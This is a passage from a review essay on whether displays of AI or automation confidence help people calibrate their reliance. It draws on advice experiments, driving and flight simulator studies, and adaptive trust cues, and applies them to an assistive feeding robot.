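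Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no such benefit. They gave groups of 20 people ten visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel, and chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six. People without AI solved 25%, and the four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that also saw the AI's probability for each option scored highest, but the difference could be due to chance. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, people who saw probabilities scored 47%, against 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. Those who saw probabilities overruled more of the AI's wrong answers (35% against 27.5%) but accepted fewer of its right ones (55% against 62.5%). If those differences are real, the probabilities made people more sceptical of the AI's answers in general but no better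 at telling which were wrong.

The puzzle experiment also suggests that people left useful information unused. The researchers took the answers from the group that saw probabilities and applied a simple rule, accepting the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the person's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, although the gain may be overstated because the researchers applied the rule after the fact. A feeding robot could use a similar rule by stopping whenever its confidence fell below a limit, so the eater would have no lamp to interpret. But a fixed limit could not allow for information the robot lacks, such as whether a carer is in the room.

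### Confidence compared with a track record

People who use a system for a while form an impression of how good it is overall, and this can outweigh its confidence on a particular case. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked 1,224 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. They varied three things about the AI that advised them:

- its confidence, which was between 50% and 80% on every case or between 80% and 100% on every case;
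- the accuracy the researchers quoted at the start, which was 60% or 90%;
- its actual accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was 55% or 95%.

Participants got no feedback during those 20 cases, but afterwards the researchers told them how many the AI had got right. The participants then judged 20 more cases, on which the AI gave everyone the same answers.

In this second half, higher confidence raised people's belief that the AI's answers were right by 0.56 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on how often they switched to those answers. The AI's track record from the first half raised switching by 0.75 standard deviations, and the accuracy quoted at the start raised it by 0.19. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate, or that they may follow an AI only once their belief passes some threshold, in which case a display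 could change people's beliefs without affecting their actions.

This result is compatible with that of the income experiment, because the two experiments varied confidence differently. Each person in the income task saw confidence rise and fall from case to case, while each person in the dating task saw figures that were all fairly high or all fairly low. The dating experiment therefore mostly tested whether the general level of confidence matters. The income task is the closer comparison for a tracking indicator, which also changes from moment to moment.

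The weight that people gave to the track record is still a concern, because that record covered only 20 cases and someone who eats with a robot's help may have seen hundreds of bites. If nearly all of those went well, the eater may stop paying attention to the lamp and be unprepared for a rare spell of bad tracking.

### Learning to read a biased signal

Experience can also teach people what a confidence figure really means. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials in about nine minutes. On each trial, dots of different colours moved on the screen for one second. An AI then named the most common colour and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct, immediately found out if their judgement was right, and earned a cent if it was.

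The dots didn't help people choose, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The AI was right half the time, so people could beat chance only by learning how its confidence related to whether it was right. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of confidence signal. With the standard signal, the AI was usually right when it showed more than 50% confidence. The overconfident signal raised this threshold, the underconfident signal lowered it, and the reversed signal was high when the AI was wrong.

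| Signal | Best rule for judging the AI correct | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the experiment, people shown the overconfident or underconfident signal did as well as those shown the standard one. The overconfident signal at first led people to accept 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but this fell to 19% in the last ten trials. With practice and feedback, people can correct for a signal that is only too high or too low.

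Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two parts. The first describes how a person turns displayed confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and the weight w is their sensitivity to the display. When the display shows 50%, the last term is zero, so b alone determines the estimate. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 adopts the displayed figure as their estimate, someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w lowers their estimate as the figure rises.

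The second part describes how b and w change after each trial. Let g be 1 if the AI turned out to be right and 0 if it was wrong, so that g − v is the person's error:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how strongly a person reacts to an error. Each has one value for trials where the AI was right and another for trials where it was wrong.

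The average person started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they put the AI's chance of being right at about 65% when it displayed 50%, and at about 89% when it displayed 90%. Suppose the AI then displays 90% and is wrong. With the average learning rates for wrong answers in the overconfident group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The person's estimate then falls from about 89% to about 82% when the AI displays 90%, and from about 65% to about 55% when it displays 50%.

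By the last trial, this group had an average b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8. A person with those values would start to believe the AI at a displayed confidence of about 66%, which is below the ideal 75% but much closer to it than the group's starting point.

The reversed signal was harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. In the model, these people's sensitivity ended at almost exactly zero, meaning they had come to ignore the display rather than continuing to trust high confidence. Those who learned ended at −2.15 and had reacted far more strongly to the AI's mistakes, with a learning rate for w of 0.50, compared with 0.015.

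A tracking indicator is unlikely to be reversed all the time, but it can be in particular situations, such as when the software confidently follows a grandchild's face instead of the eater's. Changing the cut-off would not correct this. The eater would have to learn to distrust a bright lamp when someone else is in view, and the experiment suggests that many people would struggle with this rule.

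Two features of the experiment made learning easier than it would be with most devices. The signal was so informative that someone using the best rule from the start would have been right about 97% of the time. Participants also got immediate feedback on every trial, including trials where they rejected the AI's answer. Many users of assistive devices never get such feedback. For example, a blind child whose headset names the wrong classmate may not find out.

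When feedback is missing, underreliance is especially likely to persist. An eater who accepts bad bites because the lamp is too bright soon discovers the problem, but one who refuses good bites because it is too dim gets no evidence that they were good. In the experiment, people corrected for underconfidence as well as overconfidence, but they saw the outcome whether or not they accepted the AI's answer. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that when people didn't correct for an AI's underconfidence, they rejected its useful advice more often, and so gained less accuracy from it than from a well-calibrated one.

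### Doubt expressed in words

A chat assistant can express low confidence with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested hedges in a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person knows the target pattern and describes the pieces it needs, and the AI chooses them from 24 that look similar. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and several are pink, the AI may choose the wrong one, and the person usually can't see which one it chose.

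The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such exchanges and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely and, knowing which moves were wrong, added a hedge to those. People now accepted 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones. Part of this improvement came from the more precise descriptions.

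In practice, an AI has to decide for itself where to hedge. When the researchers based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty, the benefit disappeared, because that uncertainty barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones (about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). People deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. This is direct evidence that a signal must be valid before it is worth showing.

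In both the puzzle and face tracking, the person cannot see what the machine has picked out. The person doing the puzzle doesn't know which pink piece the AI has placed, and an eater doesn't know which face the camera is following. A message such as "following the face on the left" might therefore reveal a mistake that a confidence lamp would not show.

### Letting an AI act before seeing its answer

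People who accept advice see an answer before deciding whether to use it. Relying on a feeding robot is closer to delegation, in which a person lets a system act without seeing what it will do. Zhang and colleagues tested delegation in the income experiment by having half of the participants choose between their own answer and the AI's without seeing the AI's. The AI's displayed confidence influenced these participants as much as it influenced those who could see the answer, and again it did not measurably improve their accuracy. This is useful evidence for tracking indicators because it shows that people will act on a confidence figure even when they have no answer to check it against.

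In the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, delegation let AI teammates buzz in and answer questions on their own, but a wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of a game. One AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and together the teams gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But they muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time. In 73% of cases they muted it too late, and in the other 18% they muted it too early, by an average of nearly ten questions in a 20-question game. Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting, so teams were mostly reacting to mistakes that had already lost them points.

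When teams revised their guesses after seeing the AIs' suggestions, they cited the confidence scores as the reason in only 2.2% of decisions, and they were right in 52.3% of those. They cited their own knowledge in 35% of decisions and were right in 92.4% of those. The players may have been wise to ignore such uninformative scores. The scores weren't assigned at random, so the tournaments can't show what effect better scores would have had.

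Muting the AI for a whole game is like switching off a feeding robot for the rest of a meal after one bad bite. Switching it off protects the eater from more bad bites but also gives up all the good ones. A tracking indicator is meant to allow finer decisions, and Gor and colleagues likewise recommend letting people control when an AI takes part, for example by topic. Such control only helps if people can pause and resume the device quickly.

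### Confidence and the sense of control

People who depend on a machine may care about feeling in control as well as getting good results. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, studied this sense of control by having participants press a left or right key to avoid a moving cloud of dots. On some trials participants chose the key themselves, and on others they had to press the key an assistance system chose. The system was sometimes worse than the participants, sometimes about as good and sometimes better. On half the trials, it displayed its confidence in each direction.

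The researchers measured the sense of control indirectly, by asking participants to estimate the short delay between each key press and the sound that followed. People tend to underestimate the delay between an action and its effect when they feel they caused the effect. Among the 34 participants in the analysis, this underestimate depended on the system's reliability only when its confidence was visible, averaging about 184 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 121 with the most reliable.

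Vantrepotte and colleagues conclude that people put in more effort, and so felt more in control, when the display showed that the system needed watching. If so, a tracking indicator might help users decide how closely to attend to a device, even when it doesn't change whether they use it. But the measure of control may not be very good. With confidence hidden, participants underestimated the delay more when the system chose for them than when they chose freely, and one would expect the opposite if the measure captured control.

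Participants also chose correctly more often on the free trials when confidence was visible (82% against 79%). This benefit may have come from seeing which direction the system favoured rather than how confident it was, because on free trials without confidence information the system displayed nothing. The trials on which the system chose are a fairer test, since participants saw its choice whether or not they saw its confidence. On the hard ones, their agreement with the system matched its reliability more closely when its confidence was visible.

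### How much evidence there is

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 experiments and other studies of how design affects trust in AI, published between January 2023 and June 2025 and selected from 1,565 articles. Twenty concerned explanations and only three concerned confidence. One of those three varied the wording of the AI's answers, another paired the same answers with different numerical scores, and the third showed right and wrong answers with and without expressions of confidence. The review does not combine their results, and an average over three such different designs would mean little.

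The review also shows that researchers in this field rarely observe reliance. Twenty-four of the 33 studies measured trust only by asking people about it, and only two measured it entirely through behaviour. Because the reviewers searched for terms such as "trust measurement" and "trust scale", they may have missed experiments that recorded only what people did. The difference between what people report and what they do mattered in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where participants rated the probability display as clearer than the explanations, although it did not make them significantly more accurate.

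Older studies give mixed results too. In *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022) had ten construction specialists plan a renovation with software that either did or did not indicate how reliable its predictions were. The specialists were more willing to make provisional decisions when they had the indicators, and they adjusted their reliance to the reliability shown. A study of ten people can establish only that the idea is workable.

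The same paper summarises earlier experiments on other systems. People remembered more with a memory aid that displayed its uncertainty, but confidence cues did not help them detect objects by sonar. Users of an automatic form-filling tool were slightly slower and made more errors when it showed reliability indicators. Tallying such studies for and against would be misleading, because they differ in how informative the signal was and in how well people could do without the system. Even a good signal could fail to help someone who has no better option than the system's answer, and a poor signal could fail to help even an expert.

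### What separate judgements leave out

Participants in these experiments had time to think. The income task made people wait ten seconds before submitting an answer, to encourage them to think. In the dating task, the median participant took about 17 minutes to judge 40 cases, or roughly 25 seconds each. An eater may have a second or two between noticing that the lamp has dimmed and feeling the fork. The experiments therefore show how people use a confidence figure when they have time to consider it, and people may not be able to do as much during a meal.

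In these experiments, the confidence figure also stayed fixed while people considered it. Tracking confidence can change between an eater looking at the lamp and opening their mouth, so they have to judge whether it is rising or falling as well as how bright the lamp is. Poor readings also come in runs, because someone who has slumped in a chair usually stays slumped for a while. An eater could use one bad bite to predict another, whereas most of these experiments presented cases in random order.

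Users can also help a device track them better. If the lamp dims because the eater has turned away, they can turn back, and the robot will then probably succeed. Participants in the income task had no way to make the AI's answer more accurate. Experiments that only let people accept or reject an answer can't detect this benefit, so they may underestimate how useful an indicator is to someone who is able to move. For someone who can't hold their head still, the same lamp might only draw attention to a problem they can't fix.

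People judging an AI's advice can usually check the answer itself. For example, they can see that it predicted a high income for a part-time worker and decide that this is implausible. A feeding robot's answer is an estimate of where the mouth is, which the eater can infer only from the fork's movement. By the time the fork is visibly off course, it may be too late to refuse the bite. An early warning is therefore more valuable to the eater than to someone reading advice, but the eater also has less evidence for telling when the warning is wrong.

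In the experiments, the confidence figure also appeared next to each answer, and participants had to respond before seeing the next case. Someone eating dinner may be talking, watching television or looking at the food, and doesn't have to look at the lamp before each bite.

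## Simulator experiments with displays that run continuously

Driving simulators include much of what the advice experiments left out. The simulated car steers itself while the driver does puzzles or watches a video. When fog reduces the range of the car's sensors, a reading on the dashboard changes. The drive continues without a prompt for a decision, so the driver has to notice the reading, look up and judge whether to take the wheel. The experimenter can measure how close the car came to a crash. Flight simulators work in much the same way, and experiments in the two kinds of simulator are the closest controlled tests of a tracking indicator.

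Most of the driving experiments simulate *conditional automation*, in which drivers may do other things while the car drives but must take back control when it gives a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a symbol. Researchers typically assign drivers at random to cars with or without a display of the system's confidence. However, these cars sense the road rather than the people inside them.

### Pilots and icing

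McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so bad advice can cause a stall. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

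The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

This is the fair test described earlier, because the other pilots already knew the aid's overall reliability. The updated display helped more than that knowledge alone, so the experiment is some of the best evidence that a running display can help. But some of the benefit may have depended on pilots being able to feel how the aircraft responds and undo a mistake, whereas an eater can't take back a bad bite after accepting it.

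In an earlier icing experiment by Sarter and a colleague, which had no such display, accurate information from an aid helped pilots, but inaccurate information made them do worse than they did with no aid. The harm was greatest when the aid displayed a command (what to do) rather than a status (what was happening). A lamp on a feeding robot displays a status, while a voice telling the eater to open their mouth would be a command. The icing results suggest that people would find it harder to recover from a wrong command than from a wrong lamp signal.

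### Eyes off the road

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) put 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow and gave one group a continuous display of seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how well the car could cope. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars trusted the car less and spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, but took over faster when they had to.

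Drivers can look away for longer without overrelying on the car if they do it while the car is sensing the road well, so the total time isn't enough to identify overreliance. Suppose a car senses the road well for 15 minutes and badly for 5. A driver who looks away for 12 of the good minutes and none of the bad ones relies on the car more sensibly than a driver who looks away for half of each, or 10 minutes in all. The fast takeovers in Helldin's experiment are consistent with sensible reliance, since drivers who had stopped paying attention would probably have been slow.

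The drivers may instead have taken over faster because they were watching the bars rather than the road. That is safe only if the bars fall before every failure, and a driver who depends on them may be unprepared when the sensors go wrong and the bars stay up. If the display warns of every failure, faster takeovers could come from either good judgement or dependence on the bars. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to include some failures that the display misses, as a later one did.

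*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol of an uncertain face with hand gestures. Drivers did other tasks while the car drove with varying reliability. When it failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer *time to collision*, the number of seconds before a crash if nobody changes speed or direction. They also better understood the traffic and the car's fallibility. The symbol was either on or off, appearing only in unclear situations, so it was closer to a warning than to a lamp that dims gradually.

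Trust rose with the face display in Beller's study and fell with the bars in Helldin's, but drivers handled failures better with both displays. Average trust is therefore not a good measure of whether a display is working.

### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues ran their own, more thorough experiment with 34 drivers. Each driver practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and then spent 20 minutes in a self-driving car on a motorway at 70 mph while searching for targets in cluttered pictures on a tablet fixed to the centre console. Fog varied the visibility between four levels, from about 90 metres to about a kilometre. Fog is a realistic source of uncertainty in a car's readings of the road ahead because it scatters the pulses of lidar, a laser sensor common in automated cars.

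One group had a display with an animated heartbeat and a number beside it. The heart rate was 50 beats a minute in the clearest conditions and rose to 80, 110 and 140 as the fog thickened. Whenever it rose, the screen turned red for half a second. The other group had no such display, but the researchers warned both groups that the car could fail.

During the drive, an experimenter repeatedly asked drivers to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely. Trust rose and fell with visibility only in the group with the display, so that group's trust had better resolution, in Lee and See's terms.

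Behaviour followed a similar pattern. As the fog thickened, drivers with the display solved fewer search puzzles, while the other drivers kept solving them at the same rate. Eye tracking covered the 80 seconds before the car failed. The first 40 seconds were clear, and the last 40 were in the thickest fog. When the fog arrived, drivers with the display spent about 22 percentage points less of their time looking at the tablet and about that much more looking at the road. Drivers without it divided their attention much as before.

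Across both groups, drivers' attention varied with their trust in the car. They solved about one more puzzle a minute for every additional 20 points of trust. To act on a loss of trust, drivers only had to look up.

The comparison group could also see the fog through the windscreen, but they may not have realised that it affected the car's sensors, or may have known but not thought about it. The display might therefore have worked partly by teaching people that fog affects the sensors, and a sentence in the briefing could have had some of the same effect. The red flash resembles an alarm more than a continuous display, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the heartbeat.

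The car failed only once, in the thickest fog. A stopped vehicle blocked the lane while another car was passing on the right, and the takeover request came 7 seconds before a collision.

| Measure after the takeover request | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first steering or pedal movement | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Average minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
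| Average maximum sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, so the display did not clearly make drivers react sooner. The other two differences were statistically significant. Drivers with the display left themselves more room and swerved less sharply, which suggests that they already knew what was around them. Midway through the drive, the researchers froze the simulator, blanked the screens and asked about the traffic. Drivers with the display got more answers right, which supports this interpretation.

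These are large benefits, but they come from only 34 takeovers, one per driver. The p-value for the minimum time to collision was 0.032, so a few drivers behaving differently could have changed the conclusion. The conditions also came in the same order for everyone, with the worst fog near the end. Drivers with the display were probably most cautious when the failure came.

### What watching a display costs

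Drivers in Kunze's experiment spent 12% of their time on the display just before the takeover request. They solved fewer puzzles than the other group at every level of visibility, even when the heartbeat was at its slowest. They also reported more effort, and said in interviews that they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. The display's racing heartbeat does not seem to have unnerved them, since their own heart rates and frustration ratings were no higher than the other group's.

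The drivers missed puzzles in clear weather because they relied on the car too little. It was sensing well then, so the extra checking didn't help them. But they could hardly avoid it, because people can only be sure of noticing a change on a silent display if they also look at it when nothing is changing.

The rarer failures are, the more time drivers must spend watching the display for each one. If a driver looks at the display only 5% of the time and the car fails once in 100 hours, the driver spends five hours looking at it for each failure. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep up this effort over long periods with a car that performs safely. They cite Large, Burnett and colleagues (2017), who found that people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it.

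Feeding robots may be better suited to a display in this respect. In the earlier example, the robot missed 5 bites in 100, so a lamp would matter at nearly every meal. Looking at a lamp is also less risky for an eater than for a driver, as long as the lamp is near the fork.

The largest experiment on these displays found no sign that people used them to decide when to look up. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, had 215 people watch short documentaries during a 14-minute automated drive through an Australian city. The videos appeared over the driver's view of the road. For one group, bars on either side of the video grew and turned from green through yellow to red as the car's supposed uncertainty increased.

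People with the bars looked at the video for 512 seconds on average, compared with 473 for people with the video alone. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 48 seconds less viewing with the bars to 126 seconds more. Gerber and colleagues report that 465 of those seconds with the bars and 430 without them came at low and medium uncertainty combined, which leaves about 46 and 44 seconds at high uncertainty. Viewing at high uncertainty should have been clearly lower with the bars if red bars had made drivers look back at the road.

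At the end of the drive, a pedestrian looked about to step into the road. Maps of where people were looking showed that the group with the bars was late to look at the pedestrian. This evidence is weaker than the viewing times because it comes from a researcher comparing the maps by eye. Interrupting the video at uncertain moments worked much better than the bars, cutting viewing time to 376 seconds.

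Several features of this experiment might explain why the result differs from Kunze's:

- *Experience of danger.* Kunze's drivers had practised emergency manoeuvres before the main drive. Gerber's drivers saw a demonstration of a takeover request but never had to take over, so they had little reason to learn what the bars meant.
- *The signal.* Gerber and colleagues had no real car to supply the uncertainty. They asked 18 experts to rate the drive as they watched it, and only four of the experts were rating how hard it would be for a machine to sense the scene. The bars may have told drivers little more than that traffic was busy.
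- *The position of the video.* Because it was transparent and in front of the road, eye tracking could not tell whether people were looking at the video or through it.

Gerber and colleagues did not measure takeovers, so the bars might still have helped drivers respond to a failure. But their experiment shows that people may not act on an accurate-looking display even when it is next to what they are watching.

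### A display with three steps

*Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019), a report funded by the US Department of Transportation, is relevant to the difference between discrete and continuous displays, although its labels are misleading. The researchers divided 60 drivers into three groups. All of them answered trivia questions on a tablet during a 40-minute drive, believing that a good score would earn them an extra $15.

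The "discrete" group saw a green road symbol while the car was driving itself and a red steering wheel when it requested a takeover, with no information about the car's confidence in between. The "continuous" group also had a bar, but it had only three levels: full and green when the car could see both lane lines, part full and yellow when it began to lose one, and nearly empty and red at the takeover request. A third group had the same bar with a chime when it turned yellow. The experiment therefore compared a three-step display with no confidence display, and can't show whether a smoothly changing reading is better than a stepped one. Shull's journal version of the study, *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, describes the groups more accurately as "3-stage" feedback and a control.

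The bar turned yellow ten times during the drive. Six times, the car issued a takeover request 5 seconds later, and the other four times the bar went back to green. Drivers in both groups with the bar looked up sooner after a takeover request than drivers without it, but only the group that also had the chime took control significantly sooner.

How soon drivers look up is a poor measure of how well they take over. In half of the takeovers, the tablet went black just before the request. When it did, drivers looked up sooner but took longer to regain control.

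Few drivers took control because the bar turned yellow. Across the whole experiment, drivers took control before the request only 25 times. Even if all 25 came from the two groups with the bar, those drivers waited for the request in about nine failures out of ten. Waiting was not necessarily a mistake, since no failure followed four of the ten times the bar turned yellow. A count of takeovers would also miss drivers who relied on the car less without taking over, such as by looking up at a yellow bar and keeping their hands ready.

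The drivers without the bar reported trusting the car more and feeling more comfortable with it. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that the other two groups' lower trust may have been more accurate, because the car was imperfect. That is plausible, but the drivers answered the questionnaire after the drive, so their answers can't show whether trust fell at the right moments.

### When the display stays green

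The same drivers also experienced two failures that the display did not show. The car drifted out of its lane as before, but the bar stayed full and there was no takeover request. If the driver did nothing, the simulator eventually jerked the car back into place.

Only one of the 60 drivers corrected both of these failures in time. In 63 of the 120 cases, the jerk made the driver look up. Yet when drivers later rated how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, their average rating was near the middle of the scale.

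The result shows that people who are busy with something else are very bad at catching failures that a display misses. It doesn't show that a confidence display makes people less watchful, because most drivers without a bar missed these failures too. Busy people will catch few failures beyond those the display detects, which here were six out of eight, or 75%. An eater with a similar lamp would probably do no better, and could do worse, because a driver can at least see the lane markings.

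In the other experiments, the confidence signal was accurate by design. Kunze and colleagues set the heartbeat directly from the amount of fog, and the failure came when the heartbeat was fastest. Real systems have to estimate their own confidence, and that estimate can stay high when a tracker follows the wrong face. Kunze's results show how drivers respond to a good signal, but not whether a device could produce one.

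Evidence from production cars doesn't settle this either. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), which examines their lane-keeping systems, distinguishes the detailed confidence monitors in research software from the coarse detection status that drivers see. It notes that nobody has established whether this status accurately reflects what the system perceives, or what happens to drivers when it doesn't. A lane symbol on a dashboard might look like a tracking indicator but be little more than the yes-or-no "person detected" signal described earlier.

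### Trust over several days

Researchers still disagree about how showing uncertainty affects trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) again contrasts the rise in trust in Beller's experiment with the fall in Helldin's. In *Can you rely on me?*, Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022) had 49 people ride in a simulated car that displayed its intended decision and its confidence in a critical situation. The car's prediction of what a pedestrian would do was uncertain, and the person could help it. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) report that showing the uncertainty as either bars or percentages reduced trust and made people take longer.

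Jansen and colleagues suggest that bars may lower trust because they don't show what is causing the uncertainty. A simpler possibility is that average trust depends on how much uncertainty the display happens to show. Kunze's drivers gave lower ratings when the heartbeat was fast, and people on foot in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) trusted a car more when it showed high confidence. If so, a display would lower trust in an experiment with a lot of fog, but might raise it or leave it unchanged in one with mostly clear weather. The useful measure is how trust changes as the car's performance changes, which an average over a whole drive hides.

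People can also take a poor display as a sign that the car itself is poor. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), people saw what an automated car was detecting and predicting. When they disliked the display, they also thought less of the car's abilities. Likewise, a flickering lamp might make someone eating with a robot's help doubt the robot even when it is tracking them well.

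Almost all of these experiments lasted a single session, and people might treat a display differently once the novelty has worn off. Jansen and colleagues addressed this by having 50 people watch videos of real drives every morning and evening for three days. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that a neural network had detected, and icons above pedestrians' heads showed the software's prediction of whether they would cross. Viewers could see the software's uncertainty in its mistakes, such as an outline that didn't fit or a cyclist marked as a pedestrian, but the display gave no confidence figure. Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, although inconsistent detections drew mixed reactions.

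These mistakes came from real software, which makes the signal more realistic than a heartbeat tied to simulated fog. But the experiment compared earlier sessions with later ones and didn't compare people who saw the overlays with people who didn't. The rise in trust might have come from the overlays or from watching an automated car repeatedly without anything going wrong. Large and colleagues found stable trust over five days of simulated automated driving without uncertainty displays, so familiarity alone doesn't always raise trust, but their experiment used a different task.

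Jansen and colleagues set out to study mainly what people felt and thought, including trust, perceived safety, mental workload and acceptance. Participants watched a video of a car that handled all the driving, so they could not take over, and the study could not use takeovers to measure reliance. Several said they wanted a way to intervene. If their trust rose while the software kept making the same mistakes, that trust may have become less accurate. The study is useful evidence that people can get comfortable with a visibly imperfect system, but it can't show that they learned when to rely on it.

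### From the road to the table

These results apply only partly to tracking a person, because conditions can change faster. Kunze's drivers had 40 seconds of thick fog and a racing heartbeat on the display before the car failed, which gave them time to put the puzzles aside and study the traffic. Gaspar's drivers had 5 seconds, and the bar on its own did not clearly speed up their takeovers. A tracker can lose a mouth in a fraction of a second when the eater coughs or turns. Low sun in the lens or a slow slump in the chair can last longer, as the fog did. A lamp is therefore more likely to help with conditions that last for several bites than with sudden movements, which a robot would have to handle by stopping on its own.

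Drivers can also check what a display shows against what they see. Jansen and colleagues describe work by Woide and colleagues (2022), who found that showing people the vehicles a car had detected built trust only if people could verify the detections by looking at the road. A feeding robot could allow a similar check with a screen showing the camera's picture and a box around the detected mouth, but a screen would take more attention than a lamp.

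Taking over also means something different for an eater. Every driver in these experiments had a steering wheel and knew how to use it, so they could always act on a low reading. An eater may be only the recipient of the assistance, rather than an operator like the pilots and drivers, and have no equivalent of the wheel.

Finally, a driver who sees the car's confidence fall in fog learns about the weather, but an eater who sees the lamp dim may learn that their own head has drooped or that a tremor has got worse. Some people might sit up, but others might feel that the lamp was judging their body, and switch it off or stop looking at it. These reactions could change how people rely on the device, and researchers can't measure them with a car that monitors the road.

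## Experiments comparing constant displays, warnings and other forms

A continuous display helps only if someone looks at it, and looking takes attention, as it did for drivers with the heartbeat display. Designers can reduce this demand with an *adaptive cue*, a signal given only when the system estimates that the person is relying on it too much or too little. They can also change the signal's form, such as by using a few graded warnings, a vibration or pauses in a robot arm's movement.

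### A gauge that was not enough

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, compared a constant display alone with the same display plus an adaptive cue. In an online simulator, people flew a drone along a road and looked for potholes at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they could leave the inspection to the drone or judge a photograph themselves. A gauge on the screen always showed how reliable the drone's inspection was. The analysis covers the 116 people who completed at least 15 checkpoints.

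For the first six checkpoints the weather was good and the drone's inspections were 90% reliable. Then a thunderstorm began, the view darkened, the gauge dropped and reliability fell to 50%. People who inspected the photographs themselves during the storm were right about 86% of the time, so switching to manual inspection would have improved accuracy, but people who had only the gauge hardly switched.

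The other four groups also got a cue when they seemed to rely on the drone too much. The researchers defined over-trust and under-trust with two pairs of inequalities:

over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

P_auto is the system's chance of doing the task correctly, and P_trust is the person's estimate of it. P_man is the person's own chance of doing the task correctly, and P̂_man is their estimate of it. The system can't observe the two estimates, but it can observe the person's choice. Someone who hands the inspection to the drone presumably thinks the drone is better at it. In practice, the inequalities therefore identify overreliance and underreliance, but not errors of trust that don't affect the choice. For example, a person who would succeed 60% of the time is right to use a drone that succeeds 80% of the time, even if they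 believe it succeeds 99% of the time.

The experiment tested only over-trust. The software flagged a checkpoint if the person chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more reliable. It gave a cue if it had flagged the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two. The cue appeared just after the person clicked the button, so it could influence only later choices.

| What people had | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
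|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge only | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Gauge and a red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Gauge and a falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Gauge and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Gauge and the words "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

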